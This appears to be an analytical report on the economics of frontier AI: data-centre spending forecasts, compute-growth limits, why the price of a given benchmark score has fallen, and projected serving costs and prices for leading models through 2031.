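Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. That would be at least $700 billion, more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

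Forecasts of data-centre spending differ widely. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that annual spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028. If it rose steadily, spending over the three years would total about $4.5 trillion. Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA expects $4 trillion of spending by 2030. The two forecasts may count different things, but the IEA seems to expect a much slower build-out.

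A data centre has to stay busy for years to earn back its cost. At $3.30 per chip-hour, Abilene's 400,000 chips would bring in about $11.7 billion a year if customers rented all of them every hour. The rent would cover the $31.2 billion cost in 2.7 years, not counting electricity, staff and interest. If customers rented only two thirds of the chips, covering the cost would take four years, by which time newer chips would offer far more computing for the same electricity.

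Cloud companies that spend more cash than they bring in have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference, so their plans depend on lenders and investors as well as customers. At Abilene, Oracle paid for the chips and depends on OpenAI's payments over several years to recover the money. This arrangement spreads the risk, so several companies would lose money at once if AI revenue disappointed.

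### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be possible by then. The table gives the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
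|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays between steps of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second. Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 MW. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 GW.

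The study then estimated that one company could get 8 GW for a single run, slightly more than the run would need. It assumed that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, that the largest company would control a third of that, and that the company could use 80% of its share for the run.

So far, construction has matched or exceeded this forecast. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power. The forecast was for campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so the industry reached the low end of that range about four years early. The four largest sites now have nearly 3.8 GW together, more than all the AI data centres in North America had at the end of 2023. The Stargate sites should exceed 9 GW of total capacity by 2029, close to the forecast's assumption for the largest company.

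Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that OpenAI has since leased a single campus larger than all the Stargate sites in Epoch AI's April count combined. According to the 2024 study, training on one local power supply was unlikely to exceed 10 GW. Much work remains between signing a lease and running a data centre, as the problems in New Mexico show.

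However, chips and memory were scarcer in 2026 than the study's ranking might suggest. The ranking may still hold for 2030, because the electricity projections fall far short of current growth in computing.

### Whether funding will run out after 2028

The 2024 study didn't predict how much companies would be willing to invest. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that money will become the main limit by about 2029 unless AI is a huge commercial success by then. The argument starts from the cost of the systems that train leading models.

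| Year | Training system | Operations per second (16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | 1.9 × 10²³ | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the computing speed of these systems rose about 3.55-fold a year. Better chips contributed a factor of only about 1.4, and the rest came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 barely plausible and a $770 billion system in 2030 out of reach without a commercial breakthrough. If spending stopped growing, computing speed would rise only about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years instead of six.

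The slowdown that Nesov predicts is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030. Nesov estimates that the 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ operations. By 2030, better chips would double that to 10²⁹ at the same cost, and 8-bit arithmetic would double it again to 2 × 10²⁹. The slowdown would therefore mostly affect the 2030s.

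Abilene turned out much as Nesov expected, but more expensive. It has about 400,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates its cost at $31.2 billion, above the top of Nesov's range. Measured from the 2024 system, costs grew 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.35-fold. At the faster rate, the 2028 system would cost about $216 billion and the 2030 system $1.5 trillion.

Total spending on data centres is growing more slowly than that, by a factor of about 1.45 a year in Bank of America's forecast. Abilene's cost equals 3% of the forecast for 2026, but a $216 billion system would be 10% of the forecast for 2028. If total spending kept growing at the same rate, a $1.5 trillion system would take about a third of it in 2030. Companies could plausibly fund the $216 billion system by concentrating their spending on fewer sites, but the $1.5 trillion system would leave too little for everyone else and for serving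 users.

Some replies to Nesov's essay argue that the later slowdown would be milder. If demand for chips stopped growing so fast, Nvidia would probably have to accept lower profits, and one reply estimates that this would cut the cost of data centres by 30 to 60%. Nesov answers that even the largest plausible saving would happen only once and shorten the 22 years by about three. Another reply starts from chip production instead of budgets. It predicts that output will keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips will improve 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. At that rate, the same growth would take about 17 years.

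A more important objection is that AI revenue could grow fast enough to pay for the larger systems. Nesov's argument allows for this, so the disagreement is about how much revenue developers will earn. Suppose a training system lasts five years and its developer can spend half its revenue on computing for research and training. The developer would need revenue of at least $56 billion a year to pay for a $140 billion system, and about $308 billion a year for a $770 billion system. Both figures leave out interest and all other research.

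Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether developers could pay for larger systems. Nvidia's revenue has doubled and estimated margins on leading models are wide, which suggests that they could. But much of the money for chips comes from investors and the cloud companies' other businesses, so chip sales don't measure what AI itself earns. Falling token prices also slow revenue growth. If token use grew fourfold a year while prices halved, revenue would double each year, but the cost of the largest training systems has been rising faster than that.

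On these figures, a training system of the size Nesov projects for 2028 looks affordable. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the 10 GW campus that OpenAI has leased would cost about $270 billion if the 10 GW includes cooling, well above Nesov's $140 billion. To continue the trend to 2030, a single developer would need several hundred billion dollars of annual revenue, or investors willing to pay before that revenue arrived. It would also need more than 30 GW for one system if chips kept improving at the rate expected between Abilene and Shackelford.

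## What has made AI cheaper so far

Developers can pay for larger systems only if customers find the systems' work worth its price. The price of any given level of ability has fallen very quickly. Better chips, better methods and competition between sellers have all contributed, though not equally. However, the cost of renting chips rose in 2026.

### The price of a FLOP, a token and a task

Three different prices often get mixed up in discussions of what AI costs.

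The price of a FLOP is the cost of one arithmetic operation on a chip. A GB300 that rents for $3.30 an hour and runs at 60% of its rated speed performs 10¹⁸ operations for about 31 cents.

The price of a token is what a developer charges to read or write it. It depends on the price of a FLOP, but also on the size of the model, how much memory the model has to read and the developer's margin. For Claude Mythos 5, a million input tokens take an estimated $0.79 of chip time and sell for $10.

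The cost of a completed task includes all the tokens used on it, even those used in failed attempts. If an agent's attempts cost $1 each and half of them succeed, each completed task costs about $2.

These prices can move in opposite directions. If a new model charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens before it answers, each answer costs five times as much. Token prices also don't reflect improvements in quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Those prices fall only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold per year, respectively, but the models in each class also became much more capable.

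### What a dollar of hardware buys

Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. For each quarter, it adds up the rated speed of the AI chips sold, covering 24 types, and divides by what buyers paid. It weights each operation by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts twice as much as a 4-bit one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the 49% figure in November 2026.

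Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because most of the gain came with this one change of chip generation, a trend fitted to it is a weak guide to any particular year.

A GB300 offers about 1.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H100. This is a rough calculation from the chip data, as *Trends in AI* gives no figure for it. The data imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, which reads 8 TB per second, while an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025 and reads 3.3 TB per second. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 offers 2.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but much of that advantage comes from 4-bit operations. With 8-bit numbers, the ratio for arithmetic is also about 1.5.

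Memory speed per dollar had risen by about 26% a year by the end of 2025, taking an H100 at its early 2023 price as the baseline. This figure compares only two Nvidia chips, so it isn't an industry average. But memory speed usually limits decode with long contexts, so 26% is a better guide than 49% to how fast hardware was making that work cheaper.

Neither figure includes the links between chips, which can matter more than both. In *From Fab To Token*, a talk on SemiAnalysis's tests, Nanos reports that serving each user more than 100 tokens per second cost over $2 per million tokens on H100s and under 10 cents on GB200s. Rated arithmetic and memory speeds had only about doubled. Nanos attributes most of the cost difference to faster links within the rack, which make it practical to run prefill and decode on separate chips. Nanos calls the benchmark cherry-picked, and H100s are at their worst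 at such high speeds.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips in one index. By this index, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Useful capacity per unit of computing speed therefore grew about 1.8-fold. These figures are totals for all chips, so they don't show how much more capacity a dollar buys.

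### The price of a fixed score

A more direct way to measure progress is to fix a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI did this with token prices in an early study and found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. But token prices don't count the extra tokens that reasoning models write before they answer.

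*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the cost of running AI models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Giving a model more time to reason usually raises both its cost and its score, so the study takes the cheapest way to reach each score. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Some costs fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 per question. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

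CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It finds that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up.

Chips can explain only a small part of this. Improving at 49% a year, hardware would take more than six years to produce a 13-fold fall in price. Benchmark scores may also overstate the fall in the price of useful work, because a developer can train a small model heavily on the kinds of questions a popular test contains. GPQA questions are short, so the falling price of answering them is little evidence about the price of work with long contexts.

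### Dividing the fall between hardware, methods and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, try to separate the causes of falling AI prices. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

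Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can run an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one, and none can charge much more than it costs to serve. Falling prices for open models should therefore reflect falling costs. The researchers then divided the price drop by the improvement in hardware and attributed what was left to better methods.

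The table gives the yearly fall for two benchmarks. The factors in each column multiply to give the total, and the competition row compares the trend for all models with that for open models.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Methods | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total fall per year | 5.3× | 11.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 70% of the fall in cost on the science test and half on the mathematics test. On the science test, the 90% confidence interval for methods is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8.

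Gundlach and colleagues make a small mistake when they adjust for hardware. They divide by 1.43, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. But the Epoch AI study they cite found that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. The mistake hardly changes the result, because Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% would put the gain from methods at about 3.1 on both tests.

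Which models are included matters much more. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than better hardware alone should have achieved. The narrower sample is the better guide for a buyer who always picks the best offer, but it leaves out models that didn't improve on earlier ones.

"Methods" also includes anything that isn't hardware or competition. Developers can spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run, for example by training it on the output of a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can save a factor of about ten in inference. Some of the apparent gain from methods is therefore cost moved from inference to training. Faster links between chips also count as methods, because the hardware trend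 doesn't measure them.

Competition probably became more important after the study ended, because of the price war in 2026.

The evidence is weakest for coding agents, which use the longest contexts. On SWE-bench Verified, the price of a given score fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points. Its confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

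### Whether gains from new methods depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examine whether training methods would keep improving without ever more computing power, which matters if methods account for most of the fall in cost. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

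Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same quality. Most components each cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from switching to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other improvements the researchers did not test, the total reduction for small models was under 100-fold.

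They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains.

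| Change | Gain in training efficiency at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes | 2.6× | No |
| Total | 3,360× | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. A developer with a small computing budget would have gained far less from the same discoveries. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

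The exact figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the LSTM trend would greatly change the result. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning. But the tests directly measured a growing gap between transformers and LSTMs, which shows that at least one major advance gave a larger benefit at larger scales.

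Future cost reductions from better hardware and better methods may not be independent. If the growth of training compute slows, developers may get less from existing methods and also find fewer new ones, because some ideas look unimpressive until someone tests them at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. A slowdown could also affect cheap models, since many of them learn from larger ones.

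The serving methods described earlier depend less on scale. Prompt caching saves work for a model of any size, and the savings from compressed attention depend mainly on context length.

### Why the hardest tasks became more expensive

Although reaching a fixed benchmark score became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues find in their study of prices that the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This rate is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. The researchers also cite the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

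At constant spending per question, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did overall. Spending mattered much less for competition mathematics and coding. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two tests without directly raising the cost of running the model.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the same concern about agents. He compared what agents cost to run with the time human experts need for the same tasks, and found some evidence that leading agents were becoming more expensive per hour of human work replaced. He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, customers pay for much of the improvement again each time they use the model.

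Newer models can also match an older model's score with far fewer tokens. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI analysis, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

The price of a given capability can fall while the price of the best available result rises. Suppose the best model solves a certain problem for $10. A year later, a cheaper model solves it for $1, but the new best model can solve a harder problem for $30. A customer with the old problem saves 90%, while one who always buys the best available result pays three times as much. The new capability then starts to get cheaper too. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a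 year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Total spending on AI can rise even when each task gets cheaper, because people find more uses for it. The coding-agent usage of OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That growth reflects both more tasks and longer ones, so it doesn't show that the cost per task rose.

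### Rising chip rents

Hardware stopped getting cheaper for many renters in 2026. The hourly rent for a GB300 on a multi-year contract rose 20% within a year, from $3.30 to about $3.96.

The H100 and Blackwell rents reported earlier, including those from an index of rental deals, confirm that rents rose and then began to ease in the autumn. But they cover other chips and mostly other types of contract, so they can't confirm the 20% figure for the GB300.

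Newer chips barely offset the increase. A customer who switched from H100s at $1.70 in October 2025 to GB300s at $3.96 a year later would have cut the rent per 8-bit operation by about 7%. Epoch AI's 49% figure doesn't reflect these changes, because it measures purchase prices and its data end in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices.

### A yearly balance

Whether a task gets cheaper depends on the following ratio:

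change in cost per task = growth in tokens per task ÷ (hardware gain × methods gain)

Estimates of token growth have to be based on last year's methods, because the saving from a new model that does the same job with, say, a ninth of the tokens is already counted as a gain from methods.

With hardware improving 1.49-fold a year and methods 3.1-fold, a dollar buys about 4.6 times as much work as it did the year before. A task that now needs twice as many tokens therefore costs less than half as much as it did then, and one that needs 20 times as many costs more than four times as much. The table also covers less favourable hardware prices and slower progress in methods. It assumes that margins stay constant and that nothing else changes the cost per token.

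| Case | Hardware gain | Methods gain | Combined gain | Cost with 2× the tokens | Cost with 5× | Cost with 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend up to 2025 | 1.49 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 0.4× | 1.1× | 4.3× |
| Moving from H100s to GB300s, 2025 to 2026 | 1.07 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.6× | 1.5× | 6.0× |
| Same GB300s at the higher rent | 0.83 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.8× | 1.9× | 7.8× |
| Methods at the low end of the estimate | 1.49 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.9× | 2.3× | 9.1× |

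In all four cases, tasks that double in length still get cheaper. Tasks that grow fivefold become more expensive, though only slightly on the earlier trend. The gain from better methods affects the result more than the rise in rents does, but it is also less certain.

The record-setting models were far beyond the break-even point. Their costs rose 3- to 18-fold a year despite these gains, so the work behind each answer must have grown roughly 14- to 80-fold. That growth came from larger models and longer reasoning. Neither could continue at that pace for long, because the world's capacity to serve agents grew only 4.6-fold in the latest year.

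Long contexts make the balance harder because they raise both the cost of each token and the number of tokens. In the Mythos 5 estimate, an output token costs about 2.1 times as much with a million tokens of context as with 200,000. An agent that wrote five times as much output at the longer length would therefore cost about 11 times as much to run in decode. A year of progress at the earlier trend would reduce that to about 2.3 times the original cost, and a second year would reduce it to half.

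## Whether hardware can keep much larger models affordable to 2031

Better chips make a given model cheaper to run, but developers also use them to run larger models. Extending the method behind the cost estimate for Claude Mythos 5 to the leading models of 2028 and 2031 implies that a developer could sell the 2031 model profitably for about three times the price of Mythos 5. These projections depend on guesses about future chips, model designs and training data.

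| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |
| KV cache per token | 230 KB | 560 KB | 1.4 MB |
| Cost of a million input tokens | $0.79 | $2.50 | $12.30 |
| Cost of a million output tokens | $12.50 | $46 | $67 |

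The 2026 column is the earlier guess about Mythos 5.

### From training compute to active parameters

The projection assumes that a leading developer will have chips drawing 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. The developer would train the 2028 model on chips drawing about 3 GW and the 2031 model on chips drawing 11 GW, each for three months at 40% of the chips' rated speed.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best balance depends on sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. The projection uses ratios extrapolated from published experiments: 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8, and 240 at a sparsity of 30. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the 2028 budget allows 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens of text.

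That is probably far more text than any developer has. The projection assumes 200 trillion distinct tokens, which leaves a 4.5-fold shortfall in 2028. It splits the shortfall evenly between model size and repeated data, so the developer makes the model 2.1 times as large and trains on the data 2.1 times. This raises the active parameters to 7.9 trillion. In 2031 the shortfall is 15-fold, and the same split raises the active parameters from 12 to 48 trillion.

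### How memory limits total parameters

Inactive parameters add no arithmetic, but they take up memory. If a model is too large for one scale-up system, a provider can split its layers across several systems and pass each token through them in turn, but users then have to wait for each system.

The wait depends on how long a chip takes to read all of its memory. Epoch AI's figures for a GB300 rack, 20.7 TB of HBM read at 576 TB per second, give 36 milliseconds. Rubin's memory is about the same size but much faster, and the projection puts the time to read it at only 13 milliseconds. If weights fill half the memory and caches the other half, then:

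time per pass = (systems in the chain + 1) × time to read one system's memory ÷ 2

Each system in a chain lengthens a pass by the time it takes to read its weights. The caches add only the time to read half of one system's memory, in total across the chain, because each system serves one group of users at a time. For a user to receive 80 tokens per second, at three tokens per pass, a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. That allows one GB300 rack or a chain of four Rubin racks.

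| System and year of wide use | Memory | Time to read it | Longest chain | Most parameters, at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, 72 chips, 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin, 72 chips, 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra, 144 chips, 2028 | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 440 trillion |
| Feynman, 1,152 chips, 2029 | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1.7 quadrillion |

The limits halve with 8-bit weights, and real systems would be slower because the formula leaves out the time for arithmetic and communication. Rubin Ultra was to use the new, denser Kyber rack, and the largest Feynman system would join eight of these racks. Feynman, due in 2028, will also have stacked processor dies and custom HBM, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*. The cost estimate for 2031 uses a second-year version of Feynman with 1.1 PB (1,100 TB) per system.

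If these systems arrive on time, training compute will replace memory as the main limit on model size from 2028. Even before then, a model can be spread over more than one scale-up system. DeepSeek served its V3 model on groups of 320 GPUs spread over 40 ordinary servers. It is harder to serve very large models at high speed this way, because data has to cross the slower links between servers at every layer.

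Extra inactive parameters also bring diminishing returns. *Token economics* (jianyuh, 2026) cites research in which a model with 64 experts matched a dense model with about four times as many active parameters. The extra weights take up memory that caches could use. A provider with smaller systems could therefore leave out many inactive parameters and lose only part of the benefit of a larger model.

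### The square-root rule for the cache

The projection estimates the size of the cache with the same rule of thumb as the Mythos 5 estimate:

bytes of cache per token = 0.2 × √(active parameters)

The rule assumes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. That length grows roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters.

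Based on open models, a multiplier of 0.2 is plausible, although their values range from 0.02 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.4 for Llama 3 405B. Gemma 4 31B is between 0.12 and 0.19. Kimi K2.6, with 35 KB per token and 32 billion active parameters, is almost exactly at 0.2, and Inkling is at 0.22.

The rule that cache grows with the square root of model size is best tested on models of different sizes with the same design. Llama 3 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3 model but 3.9 times as much cache per token, whereas the rule predicts 7 times. V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and about 1.4 times as much cache, whereas the rule predicts 1.9 times. Cache grew more slowly than predicted in both families, so the rule may overstate future costs.

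Better designs could reduce the multiplier too. Alderson estimates in *A brief history of KV cache compression developments* that the memory needed per token of context has fallen roughly 100-fold since 2017, while the memory of a leading data-centre GPU has grown 18-fold.

### Why input costs rise faster than output costs

Active parameters grow 37-fold between the 2026 and 2031 models, but the cache per token grows only sixfold. The cost of input depends mainly on active parameters, and the cost of output mainly on how much memory the chips have to read. Input therefore becomes 16 times as expensive, while output becomes only about 5 times as expensive.

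Serving the 2031 model with 8-bit weights takes a chain of three Feynman systems with 3.3 PB of memory in total. The weights fill 1.4 PB and leave 1.9 PB for caches, a third of which are in use at any moment. For a request with 500,000 tokens, each pass reads a cache of about 0.7 TB and adds 1.5 TB as the request's share of reading the weights, for a total of 2.2 TB. At three tokens per pass, a million output tokens take 333,000 passes. A Feynman processor die reading memory at 70% of its expected 16.9 TB per second would need about 17 hours, at $3.87 an hour.

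In 2028, the output cost depends more on the weights. They would fill more than half of a chain of four Kyber racks, and only a quarter of the caches would be in use at once. Each request's share of the weight reads would then be 4.8 times the bytes read from its own cache. The larger Feynman systems reduce this ratio to 2.2, which is why output costs rise only from $46 to $67 even though active parameters grow sixfold.

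### What the models would sell for

The prices below assume the same mix of tokens as the Mythos 5 estimate, with 80 to 95% of the input cached and sold at a tenth of the normal price.

At a 70% gross margin, the 2028 model would sell for about $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens, and the 2031 model for $30 and $150. Halving the 2031 prices to $15 and $75 would leave a margin of about 40%, which a developer could probably survive on if it no longer had to expand its computing capacity so quickly.

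These prices are for a context window of a million tokens. With a window of three million and requests three times as long, output from the 2031 model would cost about $200 to produce. A 70% margin would then require prices of $60 and $300. Input would cost the same to produce as before, because the estimate leaves out attention arithmetic.

Much longer context windows would be a greater problem. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year, and considers what models could do with 10 billion tokens of context. The leading models' windows have since stayed near a million tokens. If the 2031 model had a ten-million-token window and users filled it to the same extent, output would cost about $670 per million tokens.

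### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the margin for the 2031 model, recalculated at $30 and $150. The last column gives the input price that would restore a 70% margin, with output priced at five times the input price.

| Change | Input cost | Output cost | Margin at $30 and $150 | Input price for a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.30 | $67 | 67–73% | $27–33 |
| Cache per token twice as large | $12.30 | $134 | 55% | $45 |
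| Memory at 30% of rated speed | $12.30 | $156 | 49–51% | $49–51 |
| Cost per gigawatt twice as high | $24.60 | $134 | 33–47% | $53–67 |
| Cache and cost per gigawatt both doubled | $24.60 | $268 | 9–10% | About $90 |

No single change in the table makes the model unprofitable, but doubling both the cache and the cost per gigawatt nearly does. If the cache grew in proportion to active parameters, output would cost about $410, and the developer would roughly break even or lose money.

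A very small cache would lower the cost of output less than the rule implies. With V4-Pro's multiplier, the memory reads for a million output tokens would cost only about $7. But generating a token takes at least as much arithmetic as processing an input token, so output would still cost at least the $12.30 that input costs.

The cost per gigawatt is the weakest of the hardware assumptions. The projection applies the rate implied by recent GB300 contracts, $15.6 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, to every later generation. The memory shortage is already raising prices, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. At $30 and $150, the developer would start losing money if the cost per gigawatt rose three- to fourfold. Lockwood suggests that Rubin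 could cost nearly five times as much per watt as its predecessor, which would exceed that. But a developer that owned its chips might pay a third less than one that rented them.

The chips themselves are expected to improve modestly. From the GB300 to second-year Feynman, arithmetic per dollar rises 2.4-fold and memory speed per dollar 1.8-fold. If the earlier trends of 49% and 26% a year continued for five years, the 2031 model would instead cost about $4 for input and $38 for output. Those trends may not last, since much of the 49% came from a single change of chip generation.

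The estimate also leaves out the arithmetic for attention. If this grew from Llama 3 405B's level in proportion to the square root of active parameters, it would raise the 2031 model's input cost from $12.30 to about $18 for a token with 500,000 others before it. Developers also now sell cached input for less than a tenth of the normal price. At 2.5% of the normal price, which is what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1, the margin on the 2031 model would be 60 to 62%.

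### The reported delay to Kyber

Nvidia planned Kyber, a 600 kW rack of Rubin Ultra chips, for the second half of 2027. Each chip was to have four processor dies and 1 TB of HBM (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*). In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the rack had been delayed to 2028 because the circuit board connecting its parts was too hard to manufacture. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, Nvidia had also cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra, leaving a two-die version with about half the performance.

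Nvidia had planned to join two 72-chip racks as a fallback, but cloud companies objected to the layout and the work of operating it, so Nvidia dropped that plan as well (The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026)). Nvidia denies that Kyber is late. Taiwanese suppliers said the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap (Tu's *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (2026)).

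If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest Rubin Ultra system in wide use would be a 72-chip rack with about 28 TB of memory. A chain of four racks could hold a model with 110 trillion 4-bit parameters, less than half as many as the 2028 model has. To fit this limit, the developer could reduce the sparsity from 30 to 14 and keep the 7.9 trillion active parameters, so the cost per token would hardly change. The model would be somewhat worse, but in the projection, even raising the sparsity from 8 to 30 is worth only as much as doubling the training compute.

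The delay would also affect some developers more than others. A single scale-up system of Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, should have 295 TB of memory, enough to hold the full 2028 model at 8-bit precision. Google could serve that model without Kyber, and so could Anthropic if it obtained enough of these chips. A developer that relied on Nvidia would have to use a smaller model or accept slower output.

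The systems for 2031 are even less certain. Patel and colleagues warned in March 2026 that the 1,152-chip Feynman system was years away and that Nvidia was likely to change its plans. They also expected Nvidia to make its 576-chip Rubin Ultra system only in small numbers for testing. If Feynman came only in separate Kyber racks, a chain of four racks could hold about 550 trillion 4-bit parameters. The 2031 model could then have about 11 total parameters for each active one instead of 30.

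### The shortage of training data

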